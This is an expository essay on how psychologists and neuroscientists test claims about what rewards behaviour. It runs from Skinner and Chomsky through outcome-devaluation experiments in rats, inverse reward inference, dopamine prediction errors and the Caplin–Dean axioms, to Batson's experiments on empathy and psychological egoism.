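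A theorist could explain away every failed prediction by blaming a shifting baseline. Measuring the baseline again before the next test guards against this, but it takes time. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan note that most people who apply these methods rely on guesses or casual observation instead.

The mother can use response deprivation to predict that a shortage of reading will make her daughter draw more, but she has to take for granted that the child reads for ten minutes when nobody interferes. Explaining why the child reads at all requires something else, perhaps curiosity or her father's approval. So response deprivation shows that a theorist can make risky predictions about rewards without a fixed list of them, but not that he could explain where people's free choices come from without one.

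### A child who imitates aeroplanes

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner tried to extend reinforcement from pigeons and rats to everything people say and write. The linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed the book in 1959 and complained that it relied heavily on reinforcers nobody had identified. According to Skinner, a child who imitates the sound of an aeroplane is automatically reinforced by the resemblance. He also wrote that a scientist may find it reinforcing to publish a result that upsets a rival's theory, and that a writer whose work reaches readers over centuries may receive great reinforcement in total, even though it comes rarely and late.

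Chomsky observed that in examples like these the reinforcer need not reach the person or even exist, since he can simply imagine it or hope for it. He concluded that "reinforced by" had become a scientific-sounding way of saying "wants" or "likes". He had no objection to Skinner's definition of a reinforcer in experiments where a rat presses a lever, but he thought it useless for everyday life unless somebody could say which things are reinforcing and when.

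He made a similar complaint about the stimuli that were supposed to prompt speech. If a man looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would say that some subtle property of the painting controlled the remark. If the man had instead said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper or was hanging too low, Skinner would have had to credit a different property. We can identify the property only from the remark itself.

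In 1970 the psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale replied that Chomsky had mistaken Skinner's hypothesis for claims Skinner thought he had proved. The hypothesis was that speech obeys principles already established in experiments on simpler behaviour. It was a reasonable guess, because those principles had held for a wide range of responses, and speaking is also something an organism does. On this view, someone who credits an unidentified reinforcer is predicting that anyone who looks for one will find it.

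MacCorquodale was right that an untested claim may still be testable, and some tests already existed. In 1955 Joel Greenspoon asked students to say whatever single words came to mind, and murmured "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun. These students said more plurals than students he didn't respond to. The murmur is therefore an identified reinforcer for speech, and one could then test whether it also makes people tell more jokes or express more opinions.

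That result gives little support to Skinner's explanation of the child and the aeroplane. So far, saying that the resemblance reinforces the child's noises means only that he keeps making them. By Meehl's standard, someone would have to show that matching sounds can strengthen some other behaviour. An experimenter could give the child two buttons, one that plays back a good imitation of whatever he has just heard and one that plays an unrelated noise, and see whether he comes to prefer the first. If he did, we would learn something from Skinner's explanation that we couldn't have learned by listening to the child. Skinner reported no such experiment for this reinforcer or for most of the others in his book.

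A writer who hopes for readers after his death is harder to explain, since nothing those readers do can strengthen his habit of writing. If anything rewards him, it is something he has now, such as the thought of being read. A theorist could test this by asking whether he would still write if he knew his executor would burn the manuscripts.

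## Telling rewards apart by intervention and by measuring the brain

Telling a writer that his executor will burn his manuscripts breaks the link between writing and being read. Another way to test whether he writes for future readers would be to keep that link but make him stop caring about readers. If he then wrote as much as before, he probably wasn't writing for them. It would be hard to make a writer stop caring about readers, but psychologists have been running experiments that make rats stop wanting a reward since about 1980.

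### Spoiling the food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) fed hungry rats sugar pellets and grain pellets. The rats had to press a lever for one kind of food but got the other whether or not they pressed. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after eating one of the foods, until they refused it. For one group, this was the food they had pressed for; for a control group, it was the free food. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

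The rats that were averse to the food they had earned by pressing made fewer presses than the control group. A second experiment, which alternated the two foods within each session instead of giving them on separate days, had the same result. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

Withholding food during the test is essential to this method, which psychologists call *outcome devaluation*. If the lever had delivered the hated pellets, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing has an unpleasant result. Without food, a rat has a reason to press less only if it combines two things it learned earlier, that pressing produces these pellets and that they are now disgusting. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, call behaviour goal-directed when it depends in this way on a belief about what an action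 causes and a desire for the result.

Past rewards had trained both groups of rats in the same way, so the two groups should have pressed equally if they pressed only because food had once followed pressing. The first group pressed less because they now valued the pellets less. There was no such evidence to show whether Skinner's pigeon, which tilted its head after a reward, hoped for another.

The experimenters had identified a reward more specific than any that would appear on a short list. Both groups were hungry and each still liked one of the two foods, so a theorist who listed only "food" as a reward would have had no reason to expect the groups to differ.

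### Rats that went on pressing

According to Nelson's *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (2006), the rats in these experiments had earned 100 pellets. They pressed once for each of the first 50 and about nine times for each of the rest, roughly 500 presses in total. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500, at one press per pellet. He made half of each group averse to the pellets and tested all the rats without food.

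Averse rats trained with 100 pellets pressed the lever less than rats that still liked the pellets, but those trained with 500 pressed about as much. When Adams let the lever deliver pellets again, the averse rats in both groups pressed less, so the rats trained with 500 had also learned to dislike the food.

"It presses for the pellets" therefore explained the first group's behaviour well but the second group's badly. Someone who watched only the training could not have told the two groups apart. The pellets explain how the second group learned to press, but by the end of training those rats no longer seemed to be pressing to get them.

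A determined theorist can reply that the second group had acquired a different goal, such as the satisfaction of pressing. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) quote the psychologist Jan De Houwer's objection that this kind of reply leads to an "irrefutable claim that the behavior must be mediated by some type of goal". Nelson retells the case of a man who set out to fetch his car, passed through the back porch and stopped to put on his Wellington boots and gardening jacket. It seems more likely that the porch triggered what he usually did there than that he secretly wanted to garden, and anyone who prefers the second explanation should say what evidence would count against it.

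Adams suggested a better alternative to the habit explanation. After long training, a rat might associate the lever with something good in general and no longer with the taste of a particular pellet. Spoiling the taste would then not change the rat's goal.

In 1998 Dickinson and colleagues published an experiment that changed what pressing a lever achieved but not the value of the food. Rats learned to press two levers for pellets. The experimenters then added a sugar solution that arrived at random, every 30 seconds on average. Pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever began to avoid the one that delayed the sugar. Rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing both equally. A rat working for "something good" had a reason to switch levers, so Adams's suggestion can't easily explain why these rats didn't.

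### When an act becomes a habit

The number of presses alone doesn't determine whether a rat will still be acting for the food. The rats in the 1981 study pressed about as many times as the heavily trained rats in the 1982 study, yet they did respond when the food was spoiled. The spacing of practice may matter too. Adams found that rats trained over two days were sensitive to the change in the food's value, while rats given the same amount of training over ten days were not.

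Whether rats press less after their food is spoiled also depends on the rule connecting presses to food. Under a *ratio* rule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food, so a rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much. Under an *interval* rule, food becomes available again some time after the rat last collected it. Once the rat presses often enough to collect the food as it becomes available, pressing faster gains nothing. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams trained rats under both rules in 1983 and matched them, in some groups for the chance that a press would produce food and in others for the rate at which food arrived. Only the rats trained under the ratio rule pressed less after the food was spoiled. To explain this, Perez and Dickinson suppose that rats learn what pressing does by noticing whether more pressing brings more food.

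Giving rats a choice can prevent the habit. Kosaki and Dickinson trained some rats on two levers that produced different foods, and others on one lever while the second food arrived free. After extended training on an interval schedule, only the rats with two levers pressed less for a food that had been devalued. Colwill and Rescorla had already found that long training with several actions and foods left rats as sensitive to a food's value as before.

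Habits of this kind have been hard to produce in human volunteers. Collins notes that few laboratory experiments have shown that extra practice makes people inflexible, and in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to show it. People do form such habits in everyday life, as when they put on Wellingtons by mistake, so the volunteers may not have practised enough.

Heavily trained rats don't seem to forget that the lever produces food. In 2003 Coutureau and Killcross temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex, part of the frontal lobe, in such rats, and the rats' behaviour once again depended on the value of the food. The food and the training history were the same as in untreated rats, so the experimenters had changed the planner and not the reward.

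### A rat that hasn't tasted the change

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food after an experimenter has paired the food with nausea may not yet know that it dislikes the food, so it isn't necessarily acting out of habit. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) tested this in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, using thirsty rats that had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They injected eight rats with a nausea-inducing drug immediately after a session with the sugar water, and eight others six hours after it, when the rats were less likely to connect the illness with the drink.

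The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats that had been injected without delay did less of the second action than the others but just as much of the first. In a follow-up, every rat got the injection straight after training. The half that then tasted the sugar water again before the test did less of the first action too.

So the first action seems to depend on a stored estimate of the drink's value, which the rat revises only by drinking it. The action closest to the drink responds more directly to the illness. This difference may explain why results in earlier work disagreed. Robert Rescorla had found that a single illness could reduce lever pressing and chain pulling without the rats tasting the food again. In his apparatus, rats could reach the food without first pushing open a panel, so pressing and pulling came closer to the reward.

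An experimenter testing a reward explanation this way therefore has to check that the animal has learned of the change. The same is true of people. If a man keeps going to a restaurant after its chef has left, that is evidence of habit only if he knows the food has got worse.

### The same agent in many mazes

An experimenter can also keep the reward fixed and change the environment. Amin and Singh prove that, unless the agent finds everything equally rewarding, a suitable series of environments can reveal its rewards to any desired precision, apart from the choice of units.

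In one of their examples, an agent in a walled grid always takes the shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding but less so. In the second case, the agent would pass through y only when doing so added no steps. The experimenter then moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent goes to y and stays there. If the agent's discount factor is 0.8, this choice makes sense only if y is worth at least 0.8⁷ (about 21 per cent) of what x is worth.

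An experimenter who could freely rearrange the environment would need few experiments. Suppose a mouse lives in a set of 64 rooms and has a fixed liking for each. The experimenter joins the rooms in pairs and sees which room of each pair the mouse prefers. Each round eliminates half of the remaining rooms, so six rounds are enough to find the mouse's favourite, and another six are enough to find the room it likes least.

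The experimenter then offers a choice in each of the other rooms. The mouse can stay there for good, or take a gamble that puts it permanently in its favourite room with probability p and in its least favourite otherwise. If the mouse is indifferent between the two when p is 0.3, the room is worth 0.3 on a scale where the worst room is 0 and the best is 1. Each round halves the range of possible values for every room at once, so seven rounds determine them all to within 0.01. That makes about 20 experiments in total. The gambles give the right values whatever the mouse's discount factor is.

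A real experimenter can do much less than this, so Amin and Singh also simulated an agent on a grid of 100 squares where the experimenter could only build walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Given the agent's behaviour in a single maze, even the best of the standard methods they tried misjudged some square by more than 5. They found that choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as they could worked well for recovering the true ones.

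These examples have a long list of rewards, with a separate number for every room or square. The experiments can still determine the numbers because each must stay the same across environments.

The proof also assumes that the agent always does what is best for it. If it doesn't, the method can go wrong without anybody noticing. Suppose the mouse treats a one-in-ten chance as if it were one in four, as some people do with gambles. If it is indifferent between a room and a gamble with p = 0.1, the experimenter will conclude that the room is worth 0.1, but the mouse values it at 0.25. More environments can't correct this, because the same unknown planner produces the mouse's choices in all of them.

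### Thirsty mice in a labyrinth

Researchers have begun to use similar mathematics to infer real animals' rewards. They often use recordings by Matthew Rosenberg and colleagues (2021), who let mice roam alone in the dark through a labyrinth with 64 dead ends, one of which had a water spout. Ten mice were thirsty. Ten others had plenty to drink at home and got no water from the spout.

In 2025 Jingyang Ke and colleagues applied a method called SWIRL to the thirsty mice. It models a mouse as switching between several reward functions, each of which can depend on where the mouse has just been. The rewards they inferred were easy to interpret as going for water, going home and exploring. They also tested their model on stretches of behaviour they hadn't used to fit it, and it predicted these better than models that ignored the mouse's recent past.

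The model's success in predicting new paths shows that it found a real pattern. But a mouse that ran to the spout purely from habit would take much the same paths, and a model that assumed it wanted water would predict them equally well.

Comparing the two groups of mice doesn't quite settle whether the thirsty ones ran to the spout for the water, because the thirsty mice were also the only ones with a working spout. A better test would be to let a well-trained thirsty mouse drink its fill just before entering the labyrinth, and see whether it still runs to the spout.

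### Dopamine and surprise

All these methods infer rewards from what an animal does. Measuring activity in its brain might be more direct. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded the activity of cells in monkeys' brains that release dopamine. The cells fired in a burst when a monkey received an unexpected drop of juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired when the light came on and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped at about the moment it was due.

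This looks like a prediction error. A version of the learning rule that keeps track of time defines the error as

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward that has just arrived, V(now) is how much reward the animal expected a moment ago, and V(next) is how much it expects from here on. Suppose the juice is worth 8 and γ is 1. Before the monkey has learned anything, both expectations are 0, so δ is 8 when the juice comes. After training, the light raises the expectation from 0 to 8, so δ is 8 at the light. When the juice arrives, δ is 8 + 0 − 8 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, δ is 0 + 0 − 8 = −8.

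*Reinforcement learning and human behavior* (Shteingart and Loewenstein, 2014) reviews evidence that activating dopamine cells with light was enough to make mice learn an action, so the signal isn't just a by-product of learning. However, the review also cites evidence that dopamine cells fire more after some surprisingly bad events, and that their activity varies with other things, such as how uncertain the animal is. Activity involving serotonin, another brain chemical, is also correlated with prediction errors.

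If dopamine signals prediction errors, it isn't the reward, so we can't shorten the list of rewards by saying that people do everything for dopamine. A woman who eats the same excellent lunch every day has learned exactly how good it will be. The lunch itself therefore produces no error, but she still eats it and would object if someone took it away.

### Three axioms

To test whether a brain signal is a prediction error, researchers usually assume how rewarding each outcome is and how the person learns, calculate the errors, and look for brain activity that rises and falls with them. But a good match may mean only that the activity tracks something similar to a prediction error.

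In 2008 the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean proposed a test that doesn't require anyone to say beforehand how rewarding anything is. A person faces a gamble with known odds, learns which prize she has won, and a researcher measures the signal at that moment. If the signal is a prediction error for some reward, whatever it is, it must obey three axioms:

1. If one prize gives a stronger signal than another after some gamble, it does so after every gamble that could yield both.
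2. If a prize gives a stronger signal after gamble A than after gamble B, so does every other prize that both gambles could yield.
3. All prizes that the person was certain to get give the same signal.

The first axiom requires the signal to rank the prizes consistently, and the second requires it to rank the gambles consistently. The third holds because a prize that was certain is no surprise. With only two prizes, any signal that satisfies all three axioms is a prediction error for some reward.

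The next table compares two made-up signals for someone who can win or lose 5 dollars. The first is the amount she gets minus the average she expected. The second ignores whether the surprise was good or bad.

| Chance of winning | Prediction error, win | Prediction error, loss | Size of surprise, win | Size of surprise, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5 | −2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
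| 75% | 2.5 | −7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The prediction error satisfies the first two axioms because it is always higher for a win than for a loss, and it falls for both outcomes as winning becomes more likely. The size of the surprise violates both axioms. It is higher for a win when the chance of winning is 25 per cent but higher for a loss when the chance is 75 per cent. As winning becomes more likely, it also falls for wins and rises for losses, so no choice of rewards can make it a prediction error.

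Robb Rutledge, Dean, Caplin and Paul Glimcher carried out the test in 2010 on people who gambled in a brain scanner. Activity in the striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the posterior cingulate cortex satisfied the axioms. Activity in the anterior insula violated them, so no prediction-error model could account for it. The researchers suggested that the insula might respond to how striking an outcome is.

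The failure is more informative than the passes. The third axiom requires signals to be equal, and noisy measurements can make unequal signals look equal. In addition, the scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which reflect the activity of many kinds of cells, so dopamine may not be the reason a region passes.

### Whether the brain shows what the reward is

A signal that passes the test ranks the prizes, and the researcher doesn't have to assume that ranking or infer it from behaviour. But the test alone can't show which way the ranking runs. If you multiply both prediction-error columns in the table by −1, losses always give the stronger signal, both columns rise together as winning becomes more likely, and certain prizes still give equal signals. The reversed signal therefore also obeys the axioms, but as a prediction error for a reward that ranks losing money above winning it.

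The axioms don't exclude that reading. People reject it because they know, from what others choose and say, that nearly everyone would rather win 5 dollars than lose it. Similarly, researchers took dopamine bursts in monkeys for a sign of reward because the cells fired for juice, and they already knew that thirsty monkeys will work for juice.

A measure that depends on behaviour in this way can still be useful, as long as that behaviour is different from the one the measure is supposed to explain. People first judged thermometers by whether they agreed with the feeling of hot and cold, and later used them in furnaces too hot to touch. Similarly, a researcher can find cells that respond to juice and then test how those cells respond to something whose value is in dispute.

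In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka studied curiosity in monkeys by recording from dopamine cells. They let the monkeys choose between a picture that revealed whether a large or a small drink of water was coming and a picture that revealed nothing. The choice had no effect on the drink, but the monkeys preferred to know. The dopamine cells that responded to the prospect of more water also responded to the prospect of finding out. The recordings support adding information to a monkey's list of rewards more strongly than the choices alone, because a liking for one of the pictures could also explain the choices.

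The method would be less convincing for a reward that nobody can separate in time from others. Someone who helps a stranger may expect thanks, relief and a good story to tell, and a burst of brain activity when she decides to help doesn't show which expected reward produced it.

### Disagreement about what dopamine signals

Using dopamine to measure reward also depends on the prediction-error theory being roughly right, and neuroscientists disagree about that. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued that dopamine in mice tracks causes. In their theory, when something important happens, such as a reward, the animal looks back and works out which events tended to come before it. A dopamine burst marks an event whose causes are worth learning. Juice would then produce bursts because it matters to the monkey, not because it was better than expected.

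Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues (2025) defended the prediction-error theory with an experiment in which mice learned that a cue came before a reward. The researchers then gave extra rewards between trials. When no cue came before the extra rewards, the mice licked less in response to the original cue and their dopamine response to it shrank. When a second cue came before the extra rewards, neither response changed. The causal theory, in the form the researchers tested, could not account for this pattern.

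A prediction-error model can account for this result. Unannounced rewards make waiting more promising, so the cue is less of an improvement on waiting. However, the model makes the right predictions only with a suitable description of the time between trials, which the researchers had to find. They also trained artificial neural networks to predict rewards in the same task, and the networks developed similar descriptions on their own, which is some evidence that the description wasn't just retrofitted.

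Dopamine may also have different functions in different parts of the brain. Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues (2025) found that in the tail of the striatum of mice, it signals how far the animal's action differed from what it usually does in that situation, regardless of any reward. Such a signal could strengthen whatever an animal does often, which might help explain why a rat that has earned 500 pellets keeps pressing a lever for food it hates. It would also mean that a burst of dopamine in a part of the brain where its function is unknown is only weak evidence that the animal has just received a reward.

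### What the player thinks the game is

Qian and colleagues' model depended on how it divided up time, and models of human learning have a similar weakness. Shteingart and Loewenstein point out that such models usually assume a person already knows what the possible situations and actions are. In a standard experiment, a participant repeatedly presses one of two buttons, each of which pays out with some probability. The experimenter sees one situation and two actions. But the participant might think it matters which button she pressed last, how quickly she pressed it or which finger she used. She might think that all buttons are the same, or that she is playing against another person who is trying to guess her next move.

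People who find the same thing rewarding can behave differently because their beliefs differ. Suppose a woman wants money, and the left button pays 70 per cent of the time and the right button 30 per cent. If she knows this, she will press left every time. If she instead thinks an opponent is watching for patterns, she may switch to the right button just after a win on the left. A theorist who knows she wants money but doesn't know what she believes might conclude that she also finds switching rewarding.

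This may be why simple experiments of this kind give inconsistent results. Shteingart and Loewenstein report that people often switch after a surprisingly good payout. Yet in a four-option version, a rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss described half the participants better than reinforcement-learning models did. Some studies find that people choose each option roughly in proportion to how often it pays, and others find that they tend to settle on the best one.

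The list of rewards in these experiments is short, usually just money or points, yet theorists still can't reliably predict which button people will press. Shteingart and Loewenstein note that instructions can considerably change what people do even when they are unrelated to the payouts, but may change how many situations people think there are. An experimenter who suspects that the woman is trying to outwit an opponent could therefore tell half of the participants that a machine picks the winning button at random, and see whether that half stops switching after a win.

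## Feeling good as the reward: the case of helping others

A person's own satisfaction is much harder for an experimenter to take away than a rat's pellets or a monkey's juice, which can be spoiled or withheld. It is also the easiest reward to fit to behaviour after the fact. If a man gives a stranger £20, a theorist can say that he enjoyed being generous, and if he walks past, that he enjoyed keeping his money.

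Some people think all human motivation works this way. According to *psychological egoism*, the only thing anyone ultimately wants is their own good. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, explains that egoists don't deny that people want others to be happy, but claim that they want this only as a means to their own happiness. In the most common version, *psychological hedonism*, a person's good consists of pleasure and the absence of pain.

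The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* gives an example of an *instrumental* desire. Someone wants an espresso and believes that the best place to get one is on Main Street, so they want to go there. Their desire to go depends on their desire for coffee, whereas an *ultimate* desire doesn't depend on another desire in this way. Egoists and their opponents agree that people often help each other, but disagree about whether anyone has an ultimate desire for another person's good, which is what most philosophers mean by *altruism*.

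Hedonism meets the demand for a small set of simple, general rewards, at least as worded. Its only reward is pleasure, which takes one word to state and applies to everything people do. But hedonism seems to explain very little, because it fits both men in Popper's example equally well, the one who tries to drown a child and the one who tries to save the child.

Feinberg thinks hedonists get into this position by using "pleasure" in two senses. If it means a pleasant sensation, such as the warmth of a hot bath, hedonism is testable but false. People often take a bath just to get clean, and Feinberg mentions Russian soldiers at Stalingrad who set themselves on fire and threw themselves at German tanks. "Pleasure" can also mean the satisfaction of getting what one wants, whatever that is. Hedonism then fits the soldiers, but only because the hedonist can count destroying a tank as something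 that satisfied them.

Feinberg argues that hedonism in this second sense leads to an infinite regress. If people want only satisfaction, and satisfaction is getting what they want, then what satisfies them is getting satisfaction, and so on forever. A hedonist can escape the regress by allowing other desires as means. For example, a bored man might take up chess to have something to want, and then enjoy winning because he has come to want to win. But to predict that he will play chess, a theorist has to know what satisfies him, not only that he wants satisfaction. Alexander saw the same difficulty in crediting a smoker with an inner reward for quitting.

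### Butler's stone

Joseph Butler, an Anglican bishop, thought that the existence of pleasure counts against hedonism. In a sermon published in 1726, he argued that people enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. Without the appetite there would be no pleasure in eating, so he concluded that the appetite must be for the food itself. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick also separated hunger from the desire for the pleasure of eating. A gourmand has both, and sometimes makes himself hungry so that he will enjoy his dinner more.

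Feinberg applies Butler's argument to a possibly untrue story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger in a coach that all good deeds are selfish when they passed a sow whose piglets were drowning in a swamp. He stopped the coach and pulled the piglets out. When the passenger asked how that was selfish, Lincoln said he had done it for his own peace of mind, because he would have had none all day if he had driven on. Feinberg replies that rescuing the piglets could bring Lincoln peace of mind only if he already cared about what happened to them.

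Butler's argument doesn't cover every pleasure, since the smell of a rose can please someone who had no wish to smell it. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson found a more serious gap in *Unto Others* (1998). Even if pleasure in eating requires a desire for food, that desire may itself come from a desire for pleasure. For example, a woman wants pleasure, believes that eating will bring it, therefore wants to eat, and enjoys her meal because she wanted it. Butler was right that her enjoyment depends on wanting food, but hedonism is a claim about why she wanted food in the first place.

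Lincoln could have wanted the piglets out of the swamp in the same way, as a means to stopping a noise that upset him. Feinberg would ask why the noise upset him if he didn't care about pigs. But a car alarm can upset someone who doesn't care about the car.

Tilley (2018) agrees that Butler didn't refute hedonism, but thinks Butler's argument blocks an inference that persuades many people. They notice that they feel pleasure when they get what they want, and conclude that they wanted the pleasure all along. Feinberg illustrates the flaw in this inference with William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic, though nobody thinks it crosses in order to burn coal.

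Feinberg finds a similar mistake in another argument for egoism, that every act is selfish because the agent's own desires prompt it. Lincoln's desires would have been his own whether they were *for* his benefit or the piglets'.

### Concert tickets

If Lincoln's rescue both saved the piglets and gave him peace of mind, watching the rescue can't show which he was after. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, compare this to having one equation with two unknowns. They imagine that Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly very attentive to her rich colleague Frank. She may like him, or she may want him to take her to a concert. Then she finds that her father has sent her two tickets. If she walks past Frank to invite John, Frank can be fairly sure that she wanted the concert.

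Frank learns this because the tickets let Suzie get to the concert without him. Testing an egoist's explanation of helping in the same way requires a situation where people can get the supposed reward without helping, or help without getting it. This is possible only if the reward is more specific than "satisfaction", such as escaping an unpleasant sight or avoiding blame. Egoism became testable when psychologists replaced its single reward with a longer list, which is the opposite of what we would expect if reward explanations needed a small set of rewards.

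The psychologist Daniel Batson ran most of the tests. His *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that feeling sympathy, compassion and tenderness for someone in trouble produces an ultimate desire to help them. He calls these feelings *empathy* and distinguishes them from *personal distress*, which includes alarm and anxiety. Many experiments had already shown that people who feel more empathy help more. This finding doesn't count against egoism, because empathy might make helping more rewarding to the helper.

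### Taking someone else's electric shocks

The oldest egoist explanation of helping is that people do it to relieve their own distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism* retells a story about Thomas Hobbes, who gave money to a beggar and said that doing so relieved his own distress at seeing the beggar's distress. If that was his only aim, he could also have achieved it by crossing the road to avoid seeing the beggar.

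In 1981 Batson, Bruce Duncan and colleagues gave students a similar way out. Each student watched what she believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, doing a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. Elaine was an actor and the broadcast was a recording. After the second trial, Elaine explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked whether the student would take her place.

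The researchers told some students that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more trials, and told the others that they could leave. They varied empathy with a questionnaire about values and interests, supposedly filled in by Elaine, with answers either very similar to the student's own or very different. The table shows the share of students who agreed to take the shocks.

| If the student refused | Low empathy | High empathy |
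|---|---|---|
| She could leave (easy escape) | 18% | 91% |
| She had to keep watching (difficult escape) | 64% | 82% |

If students had helped only to relieve their own distress, many in both columns should have left when they could. Students with little empathy did leave, but those with more empathy helped whether or not they could leave. Each of the four conditions had only 11 students, so the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one student. The difference between 18 and 91 per cent is eight students, which is unlikely to be chance.

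Batson's group ran six experiments of this kind, with two ways of making escape easy and two kinds of victim. In one, they told students that the shocks would be clearly painful, and many students left when they could, even if they reported a good deal of empathy. The researchers had expected this, because a real desire to help can be weaker than the fear of pain. That is reasonable, but defenders of altruism can also adjust their explanation to fit the results unless they say beforehand how much pain empathy can outweigh.

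The other results also depend on Batson's assumption that students who left would stop feeling upset. In 1991 Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein suggested that this may not be true of people who feel empathy, since they might expect to go on thinking about Elaine. Lincoln had made the same point about the rest of his day. If students expected this, those who wanted only to relieve their own distress would have a reason to help even if they could leave.

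Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this suggestion in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could forget the victim. People who felt empathy helped more even when they expected to forget her easily.

### Avoiding blame and guilt

People might also help because others will think badly of them if they don't. To explain why empathy makes people more likely to help, an egoist has to add that people expect more blame for refusing someone they feel sorry for. Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues tested this in 1986. Students read notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet Arnold, and the researchers then unexpectedly offered them the chance to spend time with her.

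In one condition, the researchers arranged for any refusal to be secret. Each student read Janet's notes from a sealed envelope, thinking nobody else would see them, and sent back her answer in another. A letter assured her that Janet would never learn of the request if the student refused. In the other condition, the experimenter would read the notes too, and Janet would find out about a refusal.

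Students who had imagined how Janet felt offered her more time than students who had read her notes objectively, whether or not their answer was secret. If people helped to avoid blame, empathy should have made much less difference when the answer was secret.

People can feel guilty about not helping even if nobody else finds out, so an egoist can suggest that they help to avoid guilt. In 1988 Batson's group tested this by letting participants know either that most people before them had agreed to help someone in need or that most had refused. It is easier to refuse without guilt if most others have refused, and participants with little empathy helped less in that case. Those with more empathy helped about as much either way. But other people's refusals may not have worked as an excuse for them, because someone who feels very sorry for a victim may expect to feel guilty whatever other people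 did.

Another of the 1988 experiments avoided this problem by looking for signs of what people were thinking about. Shortly before saying whether they would help, participants named the ink colour of various words. People tend to name the colour more slowly if the word's meaning is on their mind. Among participants who felt empathy, those who helped more were slower on words about the victim's troubles, but not on words about praise or words such as "guilt" and "shame". However, the delays are an indirect measure of what someone wants.

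### Cheering oneself up

The evidence was more mixed for the idea that people help to improve their mood. Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued in 1987 that empathy makes people sad, and that they help because they have learned that helping cheers them up. If so, people should help less when something else cheers them up first. If they help for the victim's sake, they should help as much as before, because the victim is still in trouble.

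Cialdini's group repeated the Elaine experiment, but gave some students unexpected money or praise before asking for their help. Among these students, those who had felt empathy for her were no longer especially helpful. In a second experiment, participants took a placebo, and the researchers told some of them that it would keep their mood from changing for a while. These participants had no reason to expect that helping would cheer them up, and empathy no longer made them help more. These results fit the mood explanation better than the altruistic one.

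Batson and colleagues replied in 1989 with an experiment in which some participants expected their mood to improve soon, whether or not they helped. This expectation reduced helping only among those who felt little empathy.

John Dovidio and colleagues (1990) had participants think about one of two quite different problems that a young woman had. If participants wanted only to cheer themselves up, helping her with either problem should have appealed to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that empathy made them more likely to help with the problem that had aroused it, but not with the other.

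These later results count against mood as the whole explanation, but they don't explain why money and praise reduced helping in Cialdini's experiment. Money and praise may have distracted people from Elaine as well as cheering them up, but this explanation is as ad hoc as the egoists' suggestion about being unable to forget her.

In 1989, Kyle Smith, Jack Keating and Ezra Stotland suggested that people help for a more specific pleasure, that of sharing the victim's joy when things improve. If so, people should help less when they won't find out what happens. Smith and colleagues reported that participants who described themselves as feeling empathy were more likely to help a troubled student if they expected to hear afterwards how she was doing.

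Batson's group got a different result in 1991. In their first experiment, people who felt empathy helped no less when they would never hear about the victim again. In two more experiments, participants learned that someone in need had a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of real improvement, then chose whether to hear an update on that person. People seeking joy should choose the update more often when good news is more likely, but people who felt empathy showed no such steady increase.

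An egoist could also say that people want the satisfaction of being the one who helped, rather than the joy of seeing the victim better off. In one of the 1988 experiments, participants expected to have a chance to save someone from electric shocks. Some then learned that the person would be spared the shocks anyway. Those who felt empathy were about as pleased as participants who had done the rescuing, so being the rescuer didn't seem to matter much to them.

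### When the victim feels like part of the self

In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues argued that people who feel empathy for someone also come to see that person as partly themselves, and that this sense of *oneness* makes them help. If they were right, helping would benefit the self after all, which would undermine every experiment on empathy. The argument was a particular problem for the experiment with Elaine, which had produced empathy by making her seem similar to the student.

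To measure oneness, Cialdini's group showed people seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and asked which pair best described their relationship with the person in need. The group also asked how much people would use "we" to describe the two of them. In three studies, oneness predicted helping, and empathy made no further difference once the researchers controlled for oneness. Defenders of altruism would have expected empathy to matter even between people who felt quite separate.

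Batson and colleagues criticised the methods of these studies and ran two of their own, in which empathy again made people help more. A more basic problem is that the egoist needs people to believe they are the person they are helping, and the circles don't measure that. If Sophia saves at 30 for her old age, she is being selfish because she will be the old woman who gets the money. People who choose overlapping circles presumably mean that they feel close or similar to the other person. Very few believe that they *are* that person, and a student who did would have had no reason to ask herself whether to take Elaine's place.

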